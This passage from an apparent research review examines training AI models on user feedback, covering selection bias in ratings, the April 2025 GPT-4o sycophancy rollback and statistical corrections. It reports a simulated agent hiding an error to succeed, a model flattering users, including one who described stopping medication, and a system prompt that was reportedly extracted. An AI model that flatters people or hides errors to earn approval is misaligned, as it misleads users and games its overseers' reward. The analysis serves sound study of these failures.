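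Users can also expose only the problems they notice. A programmer will quickly spot an agent that never edits anything, but has no reason to complain about an unnoticed password leak in code that works today. The simulated booking agent in Williams and colleagues' experiments succeeded by hiding an error that only the agent could see. Frequent updates help a developer correct visible mistakes quickly, but they also let a habit that users don't notice grow through many versions in a week.

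### What behavioural signals leave out

Training on behaviour includes people who would never press a thumbs-up button, and it doesn't depend on users having strong feelings. It can also capture dissatisfaction that a heart button would miss. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns.

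Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company doesn't train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode. A guide by the consultancy Equal Experts, which refers to a privacy policy from November 2024, says Cursor enforces this mode for business and enterprise accounts. If it still does, Composer's live training reflects individual programmers more than large companies, whose code may be older and have stricter rules. Live training also misses the most dissatisfied users. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback on it, which is why Composer has to be good before live training can begin.

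Many tasks also produce no clear outcome. Wang and colleagues divided about 38,000 real conversations with coding agents into about 152,000 pieces of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. They could measure how much of the code survived in the final, merged version of the project for only 4% of these pieces. That is far more than the share of Meta's messages with hearts, but it is still a small, selected sample. The team could score a piece of work only if they could link it to code that someone had committed, meaning saved to the project's history. Work got no score if the agent only explained a bug, or failed so badly that nobody committed anything.

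Code survival still helped identify good training examples, even though most of the work had no survival score. Wang and colleagues trained a model on pieces of work whose code had survived in full, and it solved 252 of 500 benchmark problems, compared with 233 before training. A model trained on the same number of randomly chosen pieces solved 231. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the selected examples also taught the model to avoid tasks that rarely end in a commit, such as explaining code or advising against a change.

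Another disadvantage of live training is that a real user normally sees only one attempt at a request. In simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and reward the better attempts. When a single live attempt succeeds, the developer has no others to compare it with, so it's hard to tell whether the model did well or the task was easy. Meta's heart reward model had a similar difficulty with answers from different conversations. Jackson and colleagues say that live rewards are noisy and that Composer needs large batches of data to make progress.

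Finally, users may keep code that isn't good. Baumann and colleagues found that users committed 59% of the code that agents produced, and that agents' code introduced more security vulnerabilities than code written by people. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code. Some of those users may have checked it carefully, but others may have kept it because it appeared to work. A model rewarded for kept code gets the same reward in both cases. It can also be penalised for good code that a user deletes after a change of plan.

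Cursor's fast training cycle makes slow-developing problems harder to include in the feedback. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a new version can follow a few hours later. A user who notices a typing error will probably correct it in that time. A security flaw or a design that is hard to maintain may take months to cause trouble, and by then Cursor could have trained hundreds of newer versions on the assumption that the edit was a success. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits. That would make it easier to tell whether the agent completed the job, but users would still judge the work before they had used it for long.

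## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta saw its assistant's misplaced goodbyes in a limited trial, but OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT to all its users in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI then said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed to the flattery, but it has never shown how much.

### From release to rollback

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and gave users little explanation.

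Users soon began posting examples of extravagant praise. As a joke, one user pitched a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times, 2025). In a more alarming example cited by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These posts don't show how often the model responded this way.

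By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday 29 April, while OpenAI was still working on paid accounts. The company published a short explanation that day and a longer one on 2 May.

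The system prompt may have caused some of the flattery. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports wording that a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted from ChatGPT. According to this wording, OpenAI originally instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", then replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. An instruction like the original can produce flattery without any training on ratings. But OpenAI still withdrew the model after replacing the instructions, so it evidently didn't think they explained everything.

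### OpenAI's account of the cause

On 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

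The company called this an early assessment and didn't say what the primary signal was. It was even less certain about memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original rewards score a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.12 towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.06 after all three. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.05, the formula for one round of training gives the flattering answer a share of 0.2% under the original rewards, 2.7% with one change and 77% with all three. A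 developer who tested the changes one at a time would see only the rise to 2.7%. OpenAI also evaluated the combined model, but it would have needed a measure of flattery to notice a jump like this.

It isn't clear how new the use of ratings was. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first time thumbs data had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had collected it for a couple of years. Yet the statement of 29 April described thumbs ratings as a normal part of teaching the model. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings more indirectly, for example to select training examples, and turned them into a separate reward in April.

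Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI reviewed the components of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, who was head of model behaviour, said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. These remarks suggest more strongly than OpenAI's hedged statement that the ratings were a cause, but they don't include the weight on the thumbs reward or any measurement of its effect.

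### Why the checks before release didn't stop it

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company ran before launches measured sycophancy, even though its own Model Spec discouraged it. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but a model can also be sycophantic toward a well-meaning user who asks for an opinion on a business plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so building one was feasible.

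Such a test isn't guaranteed to work, since standard tests barely detected what Williams and colleagues' models had learned. But those models behaved worst only with a few susceptible users. After the April update, GPT-4o flattered people so openly that they noticed within a weekend, and even a crude test would probably have detected the change.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, to choose the update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some users in an A/B test. The standout was a version employees called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

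The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway. The company later explained that it had relied on positive signals from users who tried the model, and called the release the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. Georgetown Law lists who authorised the release and what the company already knew about the risk among the questions still open in July 2025.

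Georgetown Law also notes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing that April. With more time, OpenAI might have considered the testers' objections more carefully, but the extra time would have made little difference to the automated tests, which didn't check for flattery.

### One kind of signal for training and approval

OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs ratings, so it couldn't tell from a good result whether GPT-4o had become more useful or more flattering.

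Random assignment doesn't remove the selection bias, because people in each group still choose whether to rate, and flattery may make satisfied users more willing to rate.

Choosing between candidate versions by their popularity adds some pressure toward flattery, even if none of them was trained on thumbs-up ratings. Suppose five versions differ in how much they flatter, roughly along a bell curve, and the correlation between flattery and success in the A/B test is 0.5. The best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version would be about $0.5 \times 1.16 \approx 0.58$ standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate.

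A company can count returning users without asking anyone for a rating, so a difference between people who rate and people who don't can't explain HH's lead in daily use. But the lead doesn't prove that people came back for the flattery, because the A/B test compared whole versions, and engineers had also been trying to improve HH in science, coding and memory. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful than an ordinary one, so some of HH's appeal may have come from its other changes.

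After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the version that its test users had liked. But people who complain on social media are also self-selected, usually because they feel strongly, and OpenAI hasn't published the ratings this version received once everyone had it. Most users may have liked it or hardly noticed the change, while a minority found it unbearable.

People may also have changed their minds about responses they liked at first. Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked ChatGPT to comment on ideas for an outline, and it replied with words such as "amazing" and "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, but then wondered whether ChatGPT would ever admit that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up given right after the compliment would have recorded only the pleasure, which is roughly what OpenAI meant by focusing too much on short-term feedback.

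### How far the case supports the theory

Commentators often state the cause more firmly than OpenAI did. A 2026 forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to training on feedback taken straight from the thumbs buttons. OpenAI named the thumbs reward as one of several changes that may have contributed. Isolating its effect would require training the same update with and without that reward, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

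The April reward may also not explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this included GG. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March, so some other part of the training must have, perhaps the ordinary human comparisons that Shapira and colleagues found can reward agreement.

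The rollback undid the latest increase in flattery, but the earlier model was already flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases should not all be attributed to HH, because most users had it for less than a week and people used GG and other versions for far longer.

The case is also weak evidence on which of the three candidate causes was at work. OpenAI said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, which could happen because people in general like agreement or because those who like it rate answers more often. The company never said that the users who rate are unrepresentative. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the problem to preference when they write that users "liked flattery too much", but voluntary ratings can't rule out selection bias.

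OpenAI also did not describe a feedback loop. Its explanation concerns how it combined rewards in one update, and a single round of training can produce that kind of failure. A loop may have contributed, since users had presumably given many of the ratings to earlier versions of GPT-4o that were already agreeable. The sequence from GG to HH is consistent with a loop, but it fits equally well with two separate updates that happened to err in the same direction.

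### What OpenAI changed

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. This is the most relevant of its promises because it allows evidence other than user approval to stop a release. The company also planned an opt-in trial phase for some models. Volunteers could give earlier warning, but they would be no more representative than the users who rate responses with the thumbs buttons.

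On 29 April, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how it measures satisfaction. People came back more often to HH, the version OpenAI had to withdraw, so a measure based on return visits would have favoured it. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but the announcement gave no technical details.

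OpenAI was more forthcoming about GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model that month. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real traffic, and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

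The A/B figures come from a random sample of answers, so they don't depend on which conversations users chose to rate. But they are relative, and OpenAI didn't publish how common sycophancy had been to begin with. It also didn't state in the card whether the system that scored answers in the tests was independent of the one that supplied the training reward. If both systems missed the same kinds of sycophancy, OpenAI would have repeated April's problem with a better signal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned Goldman that a developer who tries to train sycophancy away may only teach the model to avoid it where it would be obvious.

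OpenAI still trains part of GPT-5 on user approval. That part, the router, selects either the fast model or the reasoning model to answer, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include how often users prefer the resulting responses. The router doesn't write answers, so approval can affect their content only through the choice of model.

Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed its predecessor. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

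Later system cards report more about emotional reliance than about sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced evaluations of how its models respond to emotional reliance and mental health problems, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a harder version, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's answers over a long conversation. That format could reveal whether a model becomes more indulgent as a conversation goes on. Neither this card nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a separate score for sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it internally. Readers therefore can't use these cards to check whether GPT-5's improvement lasted.

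The new evaluations measure the share of answers that comply with OpenAI's policies. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* that they don't measure whether a response helps or harms the user. An answer that praises a poor business plan may be bad advice without breaking any rule about mental health or reliance.

OpenAI also uses feedback in ways that don't reward the model for pleasing people. It tests new models on conversations in which users reported factual errors, and the GPT-5.5 Instant card warns that these conversations are not representative of all traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and also measures how often the model makes the specific mistake the user reported. Selection does little harm here, because the company is checking known failures and doesn't treat the error rate as an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments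 in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read users' responses for signs that a model has done something wrong, and then to diagnose the problem. This method can uncover only what users react to, and users who enjoy flattery rarely object to it.

In a method from June 2026, which doesn't need users to react, OpenAI has an unreleased model write new answers to real conversations and counts how often undesired behaviour appears. The Decoder reports that the company tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations, and checked the predicted rates against real traffic after release. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in these studies, all with its reasoning models, and says the technique could measure any property of a deployed model. Used for sycophancy, it would have given OpenAI an estimate it lacked in April 2025 of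 how often the new version would flatter people in ordinary conversations. The conversations come only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, so the sample depends on a privacy setting but not on whether anyone liked the answer.

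## Attempts to correct for the missing ratings

A developer who has only voluntary ratings can try to estimate what the users who left no rating thought. Statisticians have several methods for this, but each needs information about people's rating habits that the ratings alone don't contain.

### What the counts leave open

The product in the earlier example received 2,500 thumbs-up and 3,750 thumbs-down from 80,000 conversations. Those counts could come from a product that satisfies 62.5% of users, if satisfied users rate 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 12.5%. They could equally come from one that satisfies 40% of users, if both groups rate 7.8% of the time.

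Let $q$ be the share of satisfied users, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ the rating probabilities of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The counts give two equations:

$$80{,}000 \; q \, p_1 = 2{,}500, \qquad 80{,}000 \,(1-q)\, p_0 = 3{,}750.$$

There are three unknowns, so the equations have many solutions. Because a probability can't exceed 1, $q$ must lie between 3.1% and 95.3%, but every value in that range fits the counts perfectly. Dividing one equation by the other shows what is missing:

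$$\frac{q}{1-q} \;=\; \frac{2{,}500}{3{,}750} \times \frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

If 40% of ratings are positive, the share of all users who are satisfied is 50% when dissatisfied users are 1.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and 80% when they are six times as likely. To compare agreeable answers with candid ones, the developer needs to know this ratio for each style.

### Weighting, grouping and predicting

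Inverse probability weighting lets each rating stand in for similar conversations that nobody rated. If conversation $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of getting a rating, its rating counts $1/p_i$ times:

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{weighted}} \;=\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i \, Y_i}{p_i}.$$

In the example, a user satisfied with a conversation ($Y_i = 1$) had a 5% chance of rating it ($R_i = 1$), so each thumbs-up represents 20 satisfying conversations. The 2,500 thumbs-up represent 50,000, or 62.5% of the total.

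Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, set out what this method requires. Every case must have some chance of getting a rating, and the analyst must know that chance. If the analyst uses estimates $\hat{p}_i$ instead, the result falls short of the truth on average by

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i \left(1 - \frac{p_i}{\hat{p}_i}\right).$$

A developer who assumed that everyone rates 7.8% of the time would get an error of $0.625 \times (1 - 0.05/0.078) \approx 0.225$, or 22.5 points. The raw average has the same error, so the weighting would not reduce it.

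Even correct weights can produce an unstable estimate. A rating that had a 0.1% chance of being given counts for a thousand conversations, so a few unusual users can change the result. Analysts sometimes cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Weighting also cannot represent users who never rate anything.

Post-stratification is the formal name for measuring approval in each topic, or any other kind of group, and weighting it by that group's share of all conversations:

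$$\hat{Q}_{\text{grouped}} \;=\; \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N} \times \frac{y_c}{m_c}.$$

Post-stratification calculates the approval rate among the rated conversations in each group, then averages these rates, weighting each group by its share of all conversations. Suppose coding makes up a quarter of the traffic but half of the ratings, and 80% of coding ratings are thumbs-up, compared with 50% of other ratings. The raw average is 65%, and post-stratification lowers it to 57.5%. The method assumes that within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate.

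The groups can also consist of people. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) weighted comparisons of chat answers made by 1,394 people so that the group resembled US adults in age, religion, education and four other respects. GPT-5.2 then judged the resulting models against 75 principles drawn up by a representative group of Americans. The model trained on weighted data won 52% of comparisons with the one trained on unweighted data, while a model trained only on a balanced panel of 145 people won 62%.

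Demographic balance doesn't easily explain that difference. Sana and colleagues prove that their weights have the same effect on the training objective as averaging over many such panels. They trained on only one panel, so its particular members may have contributed to the difference, and so may repeated training on a much smaller dataset. The weights correct for which people rate, but not for which conversations those people choose to rate.

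Doubly robust estimation combines weights with predictions. The developer trains a model $g$ to predict satisfaction from recorded features $x_i$, such as topic and length, and uses the ratings to correct its errors:

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{robust}} \;=\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\, g(x_i) + \frac{R_i}{p(x_i)} \bigl(Y_i - g(x_i)\bigr) \right].$$

If ratings are missing at random, a doubly robust estimator gives the right answer in large samples when either the predictions or the rating probabilities are correct. This guarantee no longer holds if rating depends on satisfaction in ways the features don't capture. Suppose the developer correctly predicts average satisfaction of 62.5% but assumes that everyone rates 7.8% of the time. If only 40% of the ratings are positive, the correction term lowers the estimate from the correct 62.5% to 40%.

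All of these methods therefore depend on how well the developer understands who rates. Saito considers it almost impossible to estimate rating probabilities correctly in real recommender systems, and found that methods based on these probabilities were very sensitive to how researchers estimated them.

### A correction tested on simulated ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan also tested corrections in the simulation that showed how strongly selection by feeling distorts an average. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They then used software to group the prompts by topic.

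In the main test, simulated users always rated honestly but rated bad answers up to ten times as often as good ones. The table shows how close several methods came to the true figure of 62.5%.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Raw average of the ratings | 26% |
| Weighting by each topic's rating rate | 38% |
| Statistical model with one rating rate per topic | 36% |
| Model with separate rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the same in every topic | 85% |
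| Model with separate rates in every topic and little prior information | 30% |
| The same model with rough information about how users rate | 55% |

The weighting divided each topic's thumbs-up by that topic's overall rating rate, which is identical to post-stratification. It corrected for differences between topics, but most of the bias came from dissatisfied users rating more often than satisfied users within the same topic.

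For the most accurate model, Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users would rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users would be about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with wide margins on both figures. The model's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%. In 50 further simulations with new rating habits, the interval always contained the true figure but typically spanned 40 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre product from a good one.

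The assumptions were also close to the simulator's actual values. The assumed 7% rating rate for satisfied users was the midpoint of the 2–12% range from which the simulator drew their rates. The assumed ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users' rates was 2.5, not far from the simulator's typical ratio of about 3.2.

Estimated satisfaction depends heavily on that ratio. In a rough calculation that treats all topics as one, a raw approval rate of 26% implies true satisfaction of 35% if the ratio is 1.5 and 68% if it is 6. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys that found between 1.5 and 6 pieces of negative feedback for each positive one, so a developer might find either assumption reasonable.

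They also tried a version in which satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate. Topic weighting was then off by only 0.2 points. The model with prior information corrected for a bias that wasn't there, so it was off by 12.5 points, five times as much as the raw average.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers can get suitable assumptions from a dashboard that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Their recipe estimates $p_0/p_1$ by dividing the number of thumbs-down by the number of thumbs-up. In the 80,000-conversation example, that gives 1.5. Putting it into the equation for satisfaction gives

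$$\frac{q}{1-q} \;=\; \frac{2{,}500}{3{,}750} \times \frac{3{,}750}{2{,}500} \;=\; 1.$$

The counts cancel, so the recipe centres its assumptions on 50% satisfaction for every product. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this, but argue that the wide margins allow for products anywhere between 30% and 70%. The ratings still can't show where in that range a product lies. Checking how well a model fits the ratings wouldn't help much either, because the model with one rate per topic predicted the rating counts almost as well as the best model but missed the true satisfaction rate by 26 points.

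They also expect the assumptions to hold for later versions of an assistant as long as the feedback buttons don't change. The assumptions may fail if a new version flatters people more and makes satisfied users more likely to press thumbs-up.

The test left out 9,768 of the 20,000 answers. The software couldn't assign them to a topic, and Morandi and Viswanathan dropped them because sparse groups give unreliable estimates. Changing the grouping settings didn't alter which methods did best. In a real product, though, an assistant may handle unusual requests worst, and an estimate that excludes them could be too favourable.

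The experiment treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, so it tested whether a method could recover those scores. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge this and leave a test against human judgement to future work. A model's judgements can differ greatly from people's. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a much newer model, agreed with people's choices in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots.

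The method is also limited for training because it groups conversations by what the user asked. An agreeable answer and a candid answer to the same prompt fall into the same group, so even with a better estimate of average quality, the developer wouldn't know which answer users preferred.

### Random ratings in recommender systems

Researchers who study recommender systems have checked their corrections against ratings that people didn't choose to give. *Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (2023) divides the field's methods into those that use a randomised dataset and those that have to make assumptions about how the bias arises.

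In the best-known randomised dataset, which Marlin and colleagues collected, Yahoo radio listeners rated randomly chosen songs. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) studied how self-selected ratings affect a system's predictions and its ranking of items. One of their models let the chance of a rating depend on how much the listener liked the song.

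Schnabel and colleagues tested inverse probability weighting on the same data. They trained a recommender on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen to rate. To estimate how likely people were to rate a song they would give $r$ stars, they used Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rated} \mid r) \;=\; \frac{P(r \mid \text{rated}) \; P(\text{rated})}{P(r)}.$$

Voluntary ratings supply every term except $P(r)$, the share of all songs that would get $r$ stars. The team estimated $P(r)$ from 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700. A chat developer could estimate it by surveying users about a random sample of conversations. If 62.5% of those conversations satisfied the user, the probability that a satisfied user leaves a rating would be $0.4 \times 0.078 / 0.625$, or about 5%.

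In Schnabel and colleagues' test on the remaining random ratings, weighting reduced the recommender's mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. People liked random songs much less than the ones they chose to rate, so some of this improvement may have come from lowering all the predictions, which would make them more accurate without changing which songs the system recommended.

They also created a dataset by having 290 online workers shop for a coat. Each worker rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time they estimated rating probabilities from recorded facts, such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in many ways, but the smaller gain is what one would expect if recorded facts explain only part of people's choices.

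### Correcting the reward model

When a reward model is trained with inverse probability weighting, some ratings count more than others. In the earlier example, agreeing and correcting answers each satisfied 70% of users, but approval among rated conversations was 82% for agreement and 37% for correction. If the developer knew how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users were to rate each style, weighting would remove this gap. The 280 thumbs-up for agreement would count 25 times each and the 70 for correction 100 times each, so both would represent 7,000 satisfied users. If the developer knew only how often users rate each style overall, all ratings within a style would get the same weight, and the approval rates would stay at 82% and 37%.

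Two papers from overlapping teams apply such corrections to reward models for language models. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) weights clicks, copies and upvotes by the estimated probability that a user would react, and adjusts for reactions that don't reflect what the user thought. It reports improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a model responds to harmful requests.

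Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address products that record only positive reactions, such as Meta's hearts. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate the probability $s$ that an answer satisfies the user, and another to estimate the probability $t$ that the user would react to it. An answer with no reaction then counts as partly positive:

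$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no reaction}) \;=\; \frac{s\,(1-t)}{1 - s\,t}.$$

For example, if $s$ is 62.5% and $t$ is 5%, an answer without a reaction counts as 61% positive and 39% negative. Meta's method would count it as entirely negative.

The team tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known quality labels by simulating which good answers drew a reaction. On UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated silence as disapproval explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, and ImplicitRM explained 52%. ImplicitRM also did best on the other two datasets. Explained variation penalises scores that are uniformly too low, even when they rank the answers correctly, so it may overstate the benefit for training. But the team also trained language models with the corrected rewards, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 for safety on WildGuardMix, compared with 0.77 when the reward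 model had treated silence as disapproval.

Standard corrections were less reliable. Inverse probability weighting did worse than no correction on one dataset, and doubly robust estimation did so on another. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results to both methods still treating missing ratings as negative.

ImplicitRM has the same identification problem as an estimate of average satisfaction. The rate at which answers get a reaction is $s \times t$, and the two factors can't be recovered separately from the data. If 1.2% of answers get a heart, it could be that 60% of users were satisfied and 2% of those reacted, or that 20% were satisfied and 6% of those reacted. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. In practice, the result depends on how the two networks happen to split the observed rate into the two factors.

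The simulation also made the problem easier than it would be in a chat product. The probability of a reaction depended on whether the answer was good, not on whether it flattered the user. The lowest reaction rate the team tested for good answers was 10%, far above the rate at which Meta's users leave hearts. The safety tests in the two papers don't measure sycophancy, so it is unclear whether these corrections would make a model less flattering.

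### Asking at random

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by changing how they collect ratings. They can, for example, pick conversations at random and ask those users for a rating. This removes the selection that occurs when only people with strong feelings look for a button. If developers also pick the moment at random, ratings won't cluster at the end of conversations, as hearts did at Meta.

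Asking users directly for ratings works only if most of them answer. Suppose the developer asks 1,000 users, 300 reply, and 60% of those are satisfied. If nothing is known about the others, the share of all 1,000 who are satisfied could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. With 900 replies and the same approval rate, the range shrinks to between 54% and 64%. A short, unobtrusive question may therefore be more useful than a detailed survey that most people close, though neither reaches users who have already abandoned the product.

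Random requests still can't reveal whether people would prefer a style that the model rarely uses, so the developer also has to show them alternatives. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes asking users to compare two answers, and estimates how attentive each user is so that the developer can leave out careless choices. Leaving them out improves the data, but it could bring back selection bias if attentive users have different tastes from other users. The paper also suggests rewarding careful feedback with credits or badges, which could attract a particular kind of user.

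### Having annotators judge unrated conversations

A developer can instead have annotators rate a random sample of conversations, including ones that no user rated. This corrects for selection more completely than asking users for ratings, because annotators judge the whole sample. But the annotators aren't the people who needed the answers, and may judge them differently. The sample should therefore include some conversations that users rated, as in the BlenderBot study, so that the developer can separate the effect of selection from annotators' disagreements with users.

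An AI judge can reduce the number of conversations that people have to read. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, in which the judge scores a large set of conversations and annotators check a random sample of $m$ others:

$$\hat{Q} \;=\; \text{judge's average} \;-\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(\text{judge's verdict}_j - \text{annotator's verdict}_j\right).$$

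Suppose the judge approves of 75% of the large set. In the sample, it approves of 74% and annotators approve of 61%. The judge's approval rate is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased. The method closely resembles doubly robust estimation, except that the developer sets the sampling probabilities and therefore knows them.

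The labelled sample has to be random. *PRECISE* (2026) requires labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution, and voluntary ratings don't meet that condition. If a developer used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of annotators' labels, the correction would measure how the judge differs from the users who choose to rate, and the result would include their selection bias.

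A more accurate judge saves more work. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that lets the developer rely less on a poor judge. If a judge agreed with annotators 68% of the time, was equally accurate on good and bad answers, and 62.5% of answers were good, even the best setting would reduce the number of labels needed by only about an eighth. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges can also miss problems that users point out, so a developer can't simply use the judges' scores to fill in the missing ratings.

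Annotators also overlook some problems when they judge answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared annotators' overall scores for answers with the specific errors they had marked. Refusals affected the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies affected it much less. Asking annotators about accuracy separately, and giving them time to check facts, would produce more useful labels than asking only which answer is better.

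### Asking again later

A separate problem is that users may change their minds about an answer after rating it. A user may like a break-up message when the assistant writes it and regret sending it the next day. A second rating, requested a week or a month later, can record the regret, and comparing the two ratings shows which kinds of answers people change their minds about. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

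Delayed ratings can also be missing or inaccurate. People who have stopped using the product are hard to reach, and those who reply may remember the conversation poorly. Someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to lower the rating. Waiting also may not reduce the appeal of agreement, which lasted throughout the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### When users really do prefer flattery

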